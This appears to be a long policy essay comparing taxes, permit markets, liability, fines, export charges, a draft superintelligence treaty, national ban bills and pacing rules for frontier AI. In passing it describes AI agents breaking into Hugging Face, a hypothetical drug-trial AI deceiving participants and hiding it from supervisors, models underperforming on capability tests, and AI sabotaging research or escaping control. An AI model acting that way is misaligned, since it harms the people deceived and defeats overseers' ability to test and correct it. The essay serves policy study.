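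Faivre and Cen suggest addressing catastrophic risk by taxing the unusually high profits of the largest developers. They acknowledge that this wouldn't distinguish harmful uses of AI from good ones. Suppose a company can release a cautious model that would earn $1 billion or a riskier one that would earn $2 billion. A 50% tax would reduce those earnings to $500 million and $1 billion, so the riskier model would still earn twice as much. Lower rates for models that do well on safety tests could change the company's decision, but companies might then learn to pass the tests without reducing the danger.

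Other economists would tax tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) expect income tax to bring in less if AI replaces workers, and want taxes on consumption to fill the gap. Consumers would pay a token tax like a sales tax, while businesses that use AI to produce other goods or services would be exempt. Because taxes on computing power discourage investment, Korinek and Lockwood would mostly save them for a later stage, when AI systems use much of the economy's output for their own purposes.

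Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, explain how a government could collect a token tax. A developer would owe, for example, 10 cents on every dollar of tokens it sold, and the cloud companies that run the models would check its figures. They rate the risk to innovation as low for a token tax and high for a tax on FLOP. But if a token tax doesn't slow development in general, it won't slow dangerous development either.

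A token tax also comes too late. The developer pays it when selling access to a model, but a model can do damage earlier, during training or testing, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did. No one would pay the tax on an AI system that had escaped its developer's control. A flat charge per request could even increase the danger, because customers would turn to the most capable models to get more out of each request.

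A tax on training would come earlier, and few companies would pay it. It could also rise faster than compute. If a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP were taxed $10 million and one ten times larger were taxed $1 billion, a developer would choose the larger run only if it expected to gain at least $990 million more from it. But the tax would also apply to the compute developers use to make models safer, and Jensen and colleagues showed that this can backfire.

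| Tax on | What it encourages developers to do | What it leaves untaxed |
|---|---|---|
| High profits | Report lower profits | Risky projects that haven't made money yet |
| Tokens sold | Raise prices or sell less | Training and internal testing |
| Electricity | Compute more efficiently | Dangerous abilities that need little power |
| Training compute | Train smaller models or find better methods | Abilities that developers add after training |

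### A permit market for AI

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose a permit market to save energy and help smaller companies compete. It would cover inference, the computing a finished model does to answer a request, but not training, because they fear a cap on training would damage research.

The government would give each company free allowances every year:

allowances = amount of computation × benchmark × adjustment

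The benchmark is the energy that an efficient company would need for each unit of computation. The adjustment lets the government favour a company that runs on clean power, for example, or penalise one that broke the rules. Suppose two companies each do 100 units of computation, the benchmark is 0.9 and neither gets an adjustment. Both receive 90 allowances. One company needs only 80 and can sell ten, while the other needs 100 and has to buy ten. Companies could save allowances for later years, and would face harsh penalties for exceeding their allowances.

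Bornstein and Bedi prove that a company in their model does less computation under this system, because every computation uses up an allowance it could have sold:

computation = (k ÷ (a + b))^(1 ÷ (k + 1))

Here a is the ordinary cost of a computation, b is the price of the allowance it uses, and k describes how quickly extra computation improves performance. If k is 1 and the allowance costs three times as much as the computation, the company does half as much computation as it would without the allowance system.

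The proof assumes that a company's allowances are fixed. Under the actual proposal, a company that does more computation can get more allowances later, so companies have less reason to cut back and total computation has no firm ceiling.

A government could design a stricter market with a fixed total of permits for training compute, but trading would still be a problem. Unlike with permits to emit carbon dioxide, it matters a great deal which company buys them. If ten companies each had permits for 10²⁶ FLOP, one could buy all the others' permits and train a model with ten times as much compute as its original permits allowed. Total compute would stay the same, but the market would have helped produce the model the government was most worried about. To prevent this, the government would also need to limit the compute used to train each model.

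Encouraging efficiency has a drawback too. Bornstein and Bedi admire DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that came close to the best models at a fraction of the usual cost after the United States restricted China's access to chips. Such efficiency saves electricity, but it makes it harder to prevent dangerous AI by limiting compute.

### When liability works

Liability lets companies decide how to make their products safe and makes them pay for harm their products cause. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares it with direct regulation. Liability works better when companies know more than the regulator about the risks, but regulation works better when companies can't pay for all the harm they cause or when victims are unlikely to sue. Administrative costs also affect which is better.

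AI developers usually know their own models best, which favours liability. But if terrorists used several AI models to design a virus, victims might never learn which model had enabled the attack, and no developer could afford to compensate them all.

In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell shows how this affects spending on safety. A company facing liability chooses the spending, x, that makes this total as small as possible:

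x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

The chance of an accident is p(x), which falls as the company spends more. The chance that victims sue is q, the harm is h, and the company's assets are y. The last term is the smaller of the harm and the assets, because a company can't pay more than it has.

Suppose a $100 million precaution would reduce the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one in a thousand. The precaution would be worth $1 billion to society, ten times its cost. But a company with $50 billion in assets would save only $50 million in expected damages, even if victims were certain to sue, so it wouldn't take the precaution.

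Regulation has a different weakness in Shavell's model. The regulator can't tell which companies are most dangerous, so she sets one standard for everyone, which is too strict for some and too lenient for others. Combining a minimum standard with liability often works best, because companies that could do more harm have a reason to exceed the minimum. But if companies can pay for only a small part of the harm, liability adds nothing to the standard. This is a good argument for relying on liability for everyday AI accidents and on rules for catastrophes.

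### Punishing near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil thinks liability can deal with catastrophes as well. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024), he accepts that a court couldn't collect damages after a large enough disaster, so he would make companies pay when a smaller accident shows that a much worse one could easily have happened.

He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and can't find enough volunteers. It deceives and pressures people into joining, then hides this from its supervisors. A hundred of them suffer $100,000 of harm each, so ordinary damages come to $10 million. The court also finds that using such a system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, or an expected harm of $2 billion. Each victim would therefore receive another $20 million in punitive damages, which courts award to punish or deter.

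*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* explains that Weil wants developers to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause. The right award therefore depends on how often near misses reach court. If a system's expected harm is $2 billion and only one in ten such systems leads to a lawsuit, courts would have to award $20 billion each time. If only one in a thousand did, the award would have to be $2 trillion, which no developer could pay. For a company that could pay $50 billion, the scheme works fully only if at least one in 25 such systems causes a near miss that ends in court.

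Weil acknowledges that his plan works badly if catastrophes are likely to come without warning. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he also agrees with a critic that companies might prevent small accidents without doing much about the catastrophic risk. For example, a developer could train its system never to deceive patients but leave it just as likely to deceive people when more is at stake. Weil would reduce this problem by basing punitive damages on how closely the accident is linked to the larger danger.

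American law is another obstacle, because courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct and are reluctant to award many times the ordinary damages. In Weil's example, the punitive damages are 200 times the ordinary ones. He thinks state courts or legislatures could change these rules. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) warns that such awards might be unconstitutional and that different courts would produce very different estimates of the risk. Companies might decide to invest in good lawyers rather than safety research.

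Weil responds to the difficulty of estimating risk by arguing that every policy for reducing it requires an estimate, and that a jury has at least seen the system fail. He is right, but the jury sees a failure only after the system has been running, which is too late if the first failure is the catastrophe.

The Hugging Face break-in resembles the kind of accident Weil has in mind. Experts disagreed about whether it was mere carelessness or a warning of worse to come, so a jury could have awarded almost nothing or billions of dollars, depending on which experts it believed.

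### Insurance and advance fees

Weil would also make developers buy liability insurance, with more cover for models that have more dangerous capabilities. A developer that couldn't find an affordable policy, or raise enough money to cover the risk itself, wouldn't be allowed to deploy its model. The insurer would act rather like a licensing authority, with its own money at stake. However, a requirement that began at deployment wouldn't cover accidents during training and internal testing.

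Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, told California's advisers that insurance probably wouldn't work without liability. A company has little reason to buy insurance if nobody can sue it.

Insurers can also run out of money. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that frontier developers could insure one another against catastrophes through a non-profit insurer they jointly own. Each developer would then have a reason to care about its rivals' safety. They could raise more money by selling catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if the disaster happens. But if the developers and bondholders could raise $300 billion in total, a $1 trillion disaster would still leave $700 billion unpaid, and no insurance could compensate anyone for human extinction.

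Trout would have the government insure developers. Any company that wanted to train a model above a certain size would pay a fee in advance, based on the model's estimated risk. The estimate would come from a regular survey of experts, including people at the companies. To encourage honesty, experts would be paid more for answers that turned out to be more common than respondents had predicted. If respondents expected 10% of experts to put the risk above one in a thousand and 25% did, those who gave that answer would earn a bonus.

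This fee suits irreversible harm better than punitive damages do, because the developer pays before training begins. But although the survey rewards experts for honest answers, those answers can still be wrong, so the fee has the same weakness as a Pigouvian tax on a small chance of extinction.

### Paying for safer technology

Trout would use the fees to support safety research. Developers would choose which projects to fund, and the government would add more to projects with many supporters. Under the formula he recommends, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If four developers give $1 million each, the total is $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million, whereas it adds nothing if a single developer gives $4 million. The formula favours research that is useful to the whole industry.

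Subsidies like this are one way to pursue differential technological development, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 proposal to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones so that the protective ones arrive first. A government could pay for tools that repair software, faster ways to make vaccines, or better methods of detecting when a model is deceiving its testers. It can start without waiting for other countries to agree, and they can use the results.

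Fuel taxes and Europe's carbon market redirected some invention towards cleaner technology, such as electric cars that replace petrol ones. But an AI safety technique doesn't replace a dangerous model. It helps only if developers apply it, and it may encourage them to take more risks. For example, a developer that finds a cheaper way to control its models might use it to release a more capable model sooner.

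To find out whether subsidies work, a government would have to measure more than the number of papers or grants. If it had twice as many good proposals as it could afford, it could choose between them at random and later compare the two groups. That would show whether the grants produced extra research or just replaced money that companies would have spent anyway. The government could then check whether developers used the results in their frontier models, and whether those models failed less often in tests their developers hadn't seen. Paying developers for each flaw they fixed would be a mistake, because they could earn more by leaving flaws to fix, much as factories did with HFC-23.

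Protection also has to improve faster than the danger grows. Suppose companies need 60 days to repair a newly discovered software flaw and criminals need 50 days to exploit it, which leaves companies exposed for ten days. If a subsidy cuts the repair time to 30 days, but better AI cuts the criminals' time to ten, exposure rises to 20 days. Without the subsidy it would have risen to 50.

### Fines that developers can easily afford

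Two American states have passed laws that use fines to influence frontier developers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has similar requirements and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

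At $50 billion a year, OpenAI takes in $1 million about every ten and a half minutes. Even a developer with $500 million in revenue, the threshold for New York's main requirements, would lose only 0.2% of a year's revenue by paying $1 million.

A small fine may be enough to make a company publish a document, since publishing costs little and openly breaking the law would be embarrassing. It is much less likely to make a company delay a profitable model. California, for example, can fine a developer for breaking the safety rules that the developer itself published. If following those rules delayed a model by a week and cost OpenAI 1% of that week's revenue, the company would lose almost $10 million, nearly ten times the maximum fine. American power stations, by contrast, obeyed the limits on sulphur dioxide partly because breaking them always cost more than buying an allowance.

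### Selling permission to export chips

The United States has also tried replacing a ban with a charge. In April 2025 it stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export limits. It reversed this decision three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from these sales. In December President Trump said he would also allow sales of the much more powerful H200, in return for 25% of the revenue.

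The government's 25% share came from bargaining. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told members of Congress that the administration had once asked for 50% and he had suggested 15% before accepting 25%, according to BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026). A Pigouvian tax would depend on the harm that each chip might do. If the chips helped a Chinese developer build a dangerous model, giving the US government a quarter of the price would not reduce the danger. The arrangement also gives the government a financial reason to approve more sales.

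The charge is too low to stop Nvidia from selling. Suppose a chip costs $10,000 to make and sells for $30,000. After paying 25% of the sale price, Nvidia still earns a profit of $12,500.

Few H200s reached China anyway. In July 2026 a US commerce official told Congress the number so far was very small, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026). The first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August, after China approved them case by case. Most of the chips the two companies could buy had to stay outside the mainland, and Chinese chips already dominated the mainland market, as James reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the licensed chips after selling $2.4 billion worth in the latest quarter, according to Betz's *Nvidia halts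 China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026).

The US government had licensed nearly 580,000 H200s by then. If each sold for about $30,000, that quarter's sales came to around 80,000 chips, or one in seven of those licensed. Licensing by both governments, rather than the 25% charge, seems to have limited sales. The case is therefore poor evidence that a price can restrain the spread of powerful AI.

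BigGo Finance reports that Washington has tightened its controls again since mid-November, including those on data centres in other countries that rent computing power to Chinese customers. After so many reversals in less than two years, Chinese companies have good reason to prefer chips made in China, which the United States cannot tax or ban.

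## What would a ban on the most dangerous AI require?

Since 2 December 2026, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Officials can recognise such an app from what it produces, and can still have it removed if they find it late.

A ban on superintelligence would have to stop people from building something that doesn't exist yet, and a single failure might be catastrophic. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The signatories ranged from Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The statement was very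 short and didn't explain how governments would enforce a ban.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, try to answer that question with a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The treaty resembles the one Scher described in his talk.

### The draft treaty

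The treaty defines superintelligence as AI so much more capable than people that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test whether a model can do that, so the treaty limits what goes into making one. If a developer exceeds the limits without permission, the members assume it is trying to build superintelligence, whatever its stated purpose.

| Rule | Purpose |
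|---|---|
| No training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Stops developers from using more compute to build more capable models |
| No more than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a finished model | Stops them from upgrading existing models instead |
| Approval and monitoring of training above 10²² FLOP | Lets inspectors look for dangerous abilities and forbidden methods |
| No group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s outside monitored sites | Makes a large secret training run very slow |
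| Limits on research into more capable general AI | Stops better methods from making up for the missing compute |
| Export controls, sanctions and, if needed, disruption | Stops other countries from building what members have given up |

The compute cap is strict. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much compute as the treaty would allow. People could keep using existing models, but developers couldn't train another one on that scale. Scher and colleagues admit that their numbers are guesses. They chose a low cap because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and they think a cap that is too high would do far more harm than one that is too low. The same reasoning supports stopping at 50 tonnes when nobody knows which later tonne will kill the lake.

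A developer who wanted to train a medium-sized model, between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, would have to show inspectors its code and data. An inspector from the United States and one from China would both have to be on site and approve the run in writing. The developer could use only methods on an approved list, and the treaty's technical staff could pause the training if the model showed worrying abilities. The staff could also make exceptions for safer projects, such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

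The limit on chips is meant to catch developers who train models without asking for approval. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their top speed, they would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which is too slow to be of much use, but only about two weeks to reach 10²². The rule therefore enforces the cap much better than the lower threshold, and inspectors would probably miss many of the smaller training runs that need their approval.

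The United States and China would run the treaty together at first, each with a veto. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody else did, the next competitor would probably take a couple of years to catch up. Taiwan is a special problem because it makes most of the world's AI chips but China doesn't recognise it as a country. One precedent is that Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections under a separate arrangement, even though it isn't a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

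Countries outside the treaty couldn't buy AI chips or the machines that make them, much as the Montreal Protocol cut off trade in CFCs. If that failed, members could impose sanctions and then use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt a project, a phrase broad enough to include sabotage or military force. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, yet India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea built them after leaving. The world has survived these four countries getting nuclear weapons, but Scher and colleagues don't think it would survive one uncontrolled superintelligence.

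Threatening force could start a war, especially if the suspected country had nuclear weapons and the evidence was unclear. That danger is the strongest reason to doubt this part of the plan, and it would be hard to remove. But a treaty enforced only by sanctions would not stop a determined government.

The restrictions might last for decades. Members could lift them once researchers had years of success in making AI systems reliably do what people intend and protection against misuse had improved. Scher and colleagues concede that governments aren't ready to sign such a treaty. They suggest starting with smaller steps, such as sharing information, and adding restrictions as support grows.

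### The bills in Washington and London

Legislators have proposed bans that would take effect without waiting for a treaty. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. Under the bill, a system would count as superintelligent if it either outperformed people in most cognitive tasks or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*).

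A bill proposed by Casar and Sanders would ban superintelligence permanently, whereas the October 2025 statement and the draft treaty both set conditions for lifting a ban. The bill would also pause work on AI systems trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the treaty's cap, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written clear rules. Companies would then need a charter to build or sell advanced AI, and would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

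The proposed penalties are much harsher than the fines in California and New York. Sanders and Casar proposed up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary published before they introduced the bill. They compared these with the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The threat of prison may deter executives whose companies could easily earn back a fine.

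The sponsors present the bill partly as a way to make companies keep their promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, cites statements by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic that they would stop or delay development if their technology outpaced their safeguards. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who also support legal intervention, one of whom thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely result of the current path.

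The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January. Democrats will control both houses of the next one, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), but President Trump could veto a new version. In September he told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever wins superintelligence wins, as Roll Call reported.

Even some people who want stricter regulation don't support the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". Earlier that month he had urged the United States and China to make an enforceable, verifiable deal. A ban in one country looks inadequate if Scher and colleagues are right that it would gain only six months. American cuts in CFCs would have had the same weakness without a treaty.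 The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements, but the American pause would begin whether or not other countries joined. Six months could still be useful if the government used them to negotiate.

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, which notes that bills from individual MPs very rarely become law. ControlAI's draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, also includes powers to monitor and restrict AI development.

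More than 70 members of the two houses of Parliament, including 15 former ministers, then asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek an international agreement. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government refused to back the bill. Parliament had scheduled the bill's next debate for 13 November. The government was open to narrower national security measures, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026).

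Burnham has since sounded more worried, but he hasn't proposed a ban. On 30 November he warned that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point at which AI systems could build themselves without human control. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out the international agreement he wants. It would cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and keeping AI away from people who would misuse it. Those goals don't specify what a government should do if a developer fails a check. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had already listed a "power to stop" among the gaps in British law.

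### Defining what is illegal

Neither half of the American definition is easy to apply. People can disagree about whether a model outperforms humans at most tasks, since it may beat experts at mathematics and still fail at a routine office job. The other half, whether a system can disempower humanity, is clearer but less useful, because it could be proved conclusively only after the system had done so.

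The sponsors changed the first half before introducing the bill. In their 3 September summary, it covered any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. On the same day OpenAI released its Astra model, which the company's president said might qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios. That term usually means AI that equals people, so the original wording might have banned a product that had just gone on sale. In the introduced bill, the first half covers only systems that outperform people.

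A law can avoid some of this uncertainty by banning abilities that would come before superintelligence, since evaluators can test for those. The bill lists six such "precursor" characteristics, including an AI's abilities to deceive people, modify its own functions and help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

But the list may cover far too much. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, points out that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one characteristic on the list. The first is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. The sponsors' press release says that today's models can already automate research to build smarter AI and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is also on the list.

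Casar has said the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems, and the pause does apply only above 10²⁵ FLOP. But that doesn't answer the objection to the ban on precursors, which is a separate rule. If the sponsors' description of current models is accurate, the ban would cover models that millions of people already use. Supporters could reasonably want to ban the development of more capable models, but making it a crime to possess existing ones is a different policy and needs its own justification.

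The criminal penalties also apply to reckless violations, according to Reason. Developers often don't know what a model can do until after training it, so a company that ignored a serious chance that a large model would have a banned ability might commit a crime by training it, even without intending that result. This would encourage caution, but companies would need to know how much testing was enough to comply.

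More precise wording could fix much of the problem. A law could ban any model that reaches a set level on a standard test, such as completing 80% of a set of month-long research projects without help, rather than any model that can "automate" research. Models might hide their abilities during the test, and developers might train them to score just below the limit. But judges could apply such a rule, and companies could find out in advance whether they were likely to break it.

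In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" that would target only recursive self-improvement, and he thought some Republicans might support it. The bill would still need to define recursive self-improvement, because AI already helps people build better AI. The existing bill uses the term once without explaining it. One workable rule would require a person to approve every large training run and every change to a model's goals. An inspector could check that the approvals were given, but not whether the person understood them.

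The draft treaty mostly avoids these arguments by basing its ban on compute, which inspectors can measure. But this rule would forbid some harmless models and allow any dangerous ones that developers could train with less compute.

### When less compute is enough

Better training methods would gradually weaken the treaty's compute cap. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would fit under the cap in a little over four years.

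Governments could keep lowering the cap, but they would also have to lower the limit on unmonitored chips. If that limit began at 16 H100s, it would fall to about five after one year and fewer than two after the second. By the third year, even a single H100 would exceed it. Eventually the rules would have to cover ordinary home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider impractical and wrong.

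They would restrict research to avoid this, although they concede that such restrictions are controversial and normally a bad idea. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the work they want to stop. Governments would interview these people, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. If inspectors found an unfamiliar method in a developer's code, that would also be evidence of forbidden research.

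Enforcing this would be much harder than counting chips. Researchers can develop an idea in private and test it on a small computer, and if the idea leaks, governments can't make everyone forget it. Progress may also come in jumps. By the same 2024 estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of seven, which equals nearly two years of ordinary progress.

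The restrictions could be useful even if they were imperfect. If they slowed progress so that the compute needed fell by a third each year instead of two-thirds, the 10²⁶ FLOP model would stay above the cap for about 11 years rather than four. Governments would gain about seven years, unless someone made another discovery like the transformer.

The bigger threat to the plan may be AI itself, because the treaty would let people keep using existing models, which increasingly do AI research. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if AI could automate much of its own development, governments would have to control how people used models as well as how they trained them, which would require more invasive inspections. They were writing in 2025, before METR found that Anthropic's AI was speeding up the company's research. A treaty signed now would probably need some of those controls from the start.

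### Finding secret projects

Many sceptics think governments can't constrain AI development at all. The potential rewards are enormous, and software is much easier to hide than missiles. Countries also don't trust one another, and a government that suspects its rival of cheating has a reason to cheat too.

Supporters of a treaty reply that inspectors can look for chips and data centres instead of software. Scher and colleagues would trace existing chips through sales records, power use, satellite images, intelligence and surprise inspections, and track new ones from the factory. A treaty couldn't rely on owners to volunteer their chips for monitoring, because China and the United States would each assume that the other was hiding some.

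This answer is good for large data centres but weaker for small groups of chips. Suppose a government secretly linked 100 sites with 16 H100s each. With fast enough connections, the chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about two weeks at half their peak speed. The treaty would forbid linking the sites, but inspectors wouldn't routinely visit sites that small. Slow internet connections make this kind of training difficult today, so the safety of the 16-chip limit depends partly on that problem remaining unsolved.

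Inspectors also can't stop a country from openly breaking the treaty. A government that expelled them from a data centre with 100,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about six hours and 10²⁶ in a little over three weeks. Other countries would have to agree on a response and carry it out within that time. Scientists took about six years to trace the illegal CFC-11 to eastern China, and even a fast diplomatic response usually takes months.

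Destroying the chips and the factories that make them would give the world much more warning. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against this because people could no longer use existing AI and governments would be even less likely to agree. The choice makes their treaty more realistic, but its success then depends on members being ready to act within days.

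The sceptics are therefore right that no inspection system could guarantee that superintelligence would never be built. Inspections could still slow its development, since a secret project with a few thousand hidden chips would progress much more slowly than companies that can openly buy hundreds of thousands.

### The cost of a ban

The treaty's most obvious drawback is that people would go without whatever only a more capable general AI system could provide, perhaps including cures for diseases that kill millions of people a year. They would keep today's models and could still develop specialised systems for medicine or driving.

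Scher and colleagues argue that this is worth giving up because many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%. Jones's model only partly supports their argument. With γ at 2, a 10% risk would be far too high if AI brought only faster growth, but acceptable if it also doubled life expectancy. The case for a ban then depends on how likely those medical benefits are and whether people could get them more safely by waiting.

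A temporary ban is much easier to defend on this point than a permanent one. If a 20-year delay cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 1%, people alive when it ended could still enjoy most of the benefits, though many others would die before the cures arrived. A permanent ban would give up those benefits even if researchers later found a safe way to build superintelligence. Congress could then repeal the American bill, but a law that stated the condition for lifting the ban would give researchers a clearer goal.

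A ban would also give governments more power, because they would know where the world's AI chips were, monitor how people used them and keep track of researchers. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse this power, but they think the alternative is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. To reduce the danger of government abuse, Scher and colleagues would keep the new powers narrow, make their use public and share control between countries.

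Their comparison is persuasive only if superintelligence is likely to arrive fairly soon. If it isn't, people would live under the surveillance without having escaped anything. The proposed safeguards also look weak, because the two governments with vetoes would have the most power to abuse. A hospital in Brazil that wanted to train a model for two weeks on $500,000 worth of chips could need written permission from both Washington and Beijing, unless the treaty's staff had granted it an exception. Raising the lower threshold would exempt the hospital but also let more secret research go unnoticed.

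## Can limits on the pace of development combine the two approaches?

Pacing means limiting how fast companies improve frontier models. Like a ban, it sets a legal limit that companies can't pay to exceed, but like a tax, it leaves development legal and lets them decide how to use what the limit allows. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to help develop the tools for pacing. The policy writer Anton Leicht supports choosing a speed, but he complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that no one knows what pacing would mean in practice.

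Limiting a rate delays reaching a catastrophic threshold but does not rule it out. Suppose waste builds up in a lake and the hundredth tonne will kill the fish. If factories add five tonnes a year instead of ten, the fish die after 20 years instead of 10. The delay saves the fish only if someone uses it to find a way to clean the water.

### Four ways to slow a developer

*How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, gives the US government four options. The government would start with the simplest and move towards the hardest, using either the second or the third but not both.

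The simplest limit is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. The government could require companies to use all their compute to run existing models for outside customers, and auditors would check that they did. A company could still prepare training data in advance and find cheaper ways to run its models, but it couldn't train a new frontier model. The Project sees a pause as a stopgap until the government is ready to let training resume under other rules.

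The second option requires companies to reserve minimum shares of their compute, for example 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research. That leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. A company might get around the first minimum by selling access to a partner that uses the model to produce training data and sends it back. The Project would therefore forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on what customers type.

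The safety share is harder to police, because most research improves safety and capability together. The Project would make companies publish the code and results, so a company that used its safety compute to build better models would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. But companies would keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid publishing them, which would make the experiments less useful. The Project suggests starting at about 5% and raising the share once the rules work. Regulators would also test models and adjust the shares if progress was too fast, so a company might train its models to do badly on the tests.

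*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), an updated proposal, would cap capability research at 15% of a company's compute. Larsen and Dean estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They don't expect a year to be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to negotiate something more lasting.

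A cap on the share of compute used for capability research gets weaker as companies buy more chips. The company in Larsen and Dean's example uses 64% of its compute for capability research. If its total compute doubles every six months, then in a little over a year 15% of the total will be as much as 64% is today. A cap set at a fixed amount would avoid this. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) mentions the possibility of holding spending on compute for AI research to 10% of what companies spend on all their compute at the end of 2026.

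Under the third option, only models that finished training at least nine months earlier could help with AI research. Auditors would have to look at what a company's models were doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. The Project's modelling suggests that, compared with minimum compute shares, this rule would allow faster progress at first and slower progress later, when models are more dangerous. It would also delay the point at which AI could sabotage research or train its successor to serve its own goals. People who doubt that AI will speed up research much can accept the rule fairly easily, because if they are right, it will barely slow research.

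A company could break the rule by running a newer model on chips that auditors didn't know about. Lifland (2026) therefore argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every pacing rule needs a full account of a company's compute, even one that doesn't mention compute. Under Larsen and Dean's plan, companies would log every job and the chip-hours it used, sort the jobs by purpose, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to check.

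The fourth option limits risk directly. Independent assessors, with the same access as employees, would estimate the chance that a company's activities over a coming period would cause an existential catastrophe. The company would have to keep that chance below a ceiling, such as 1% a month, but could choose how to do so, perhaps by using a less efficient but safer design. This option therefore comes closest to the flexibility of a Pigouvian tax.

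The 1% figure comes from an illustration in which the Project imagines that AI takes 18 months to go from automating all coding to beating top experts at almost everything, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover during that period. It supposes that the ceiling could cut that risk to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months would indeed produce a total risk of about 42%. But pacing is supposed to lengthen this period. Over 30 months, the same ceiling would allow a total risk of about 60%, so the government would need to limit the total risk as well as the monthly rate.

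Even 1% is an enormous risk. The Project notes that American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour of flight.

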